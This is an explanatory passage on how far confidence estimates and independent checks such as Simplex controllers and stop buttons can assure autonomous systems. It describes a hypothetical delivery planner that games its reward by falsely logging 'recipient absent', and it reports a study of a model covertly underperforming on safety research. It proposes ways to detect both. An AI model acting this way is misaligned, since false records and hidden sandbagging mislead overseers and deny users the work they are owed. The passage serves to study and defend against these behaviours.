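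People make mistakes as well. Sha's example is a pump that lets a patient press a button for more painkiller after surgery. Nobody can verify that the patient will act safely, and the drug can kill, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. An engineer could put the Simplex check between a remote operator and the robot's motors. But this takes control away from the operator when the check is wrong, for instance when falling snow causes false laser echoes and the robot refuses to move. A compromise would let the operator override the check only at walking pace or below.

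### Ability and effort

Confidence estimates describe what a system can do, so they don't reveal whether it is pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose training rewards the robot's route planner for having few late deliveries, and the planner learns to record "recipient absent" whenever a parcel is running late. The camera module is confident and correct about the corridor, and the planner correctly predicts that the parcel won't count as late. A monitor trained to detect navigation errors finds none, even though the parcels don't arrive.

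The alignment factor proposed by Israelsen and colleagues comes closest to addressing this, because it assesses whether the system has translated the user's wishes correctly. But a system may represent an instruction correctly and still not act on it. In "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

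A low score alone can't show whether a system lacked the ability or didn't use it. One test is to give the system pairs of equally difficult tasks that differ only in their stated purpose. If it does consistently worse for one purpose, lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. Records that the system can't alter also help. In the parcel example, the company could ask the recipients.

Controls that don't depend on the system's own estimates remain useful in such cases. A stop button works whatever the planner has learned to pursue, and Sha's sorting system gives correct results with any fast method, including one designed to cheat. But this protection covers only requirements that someone can turn into a check. An engineer can program "stay 0.2 metres from obstacles" into the decision module, but has no formula for "make a real effort to deliver the parcel".
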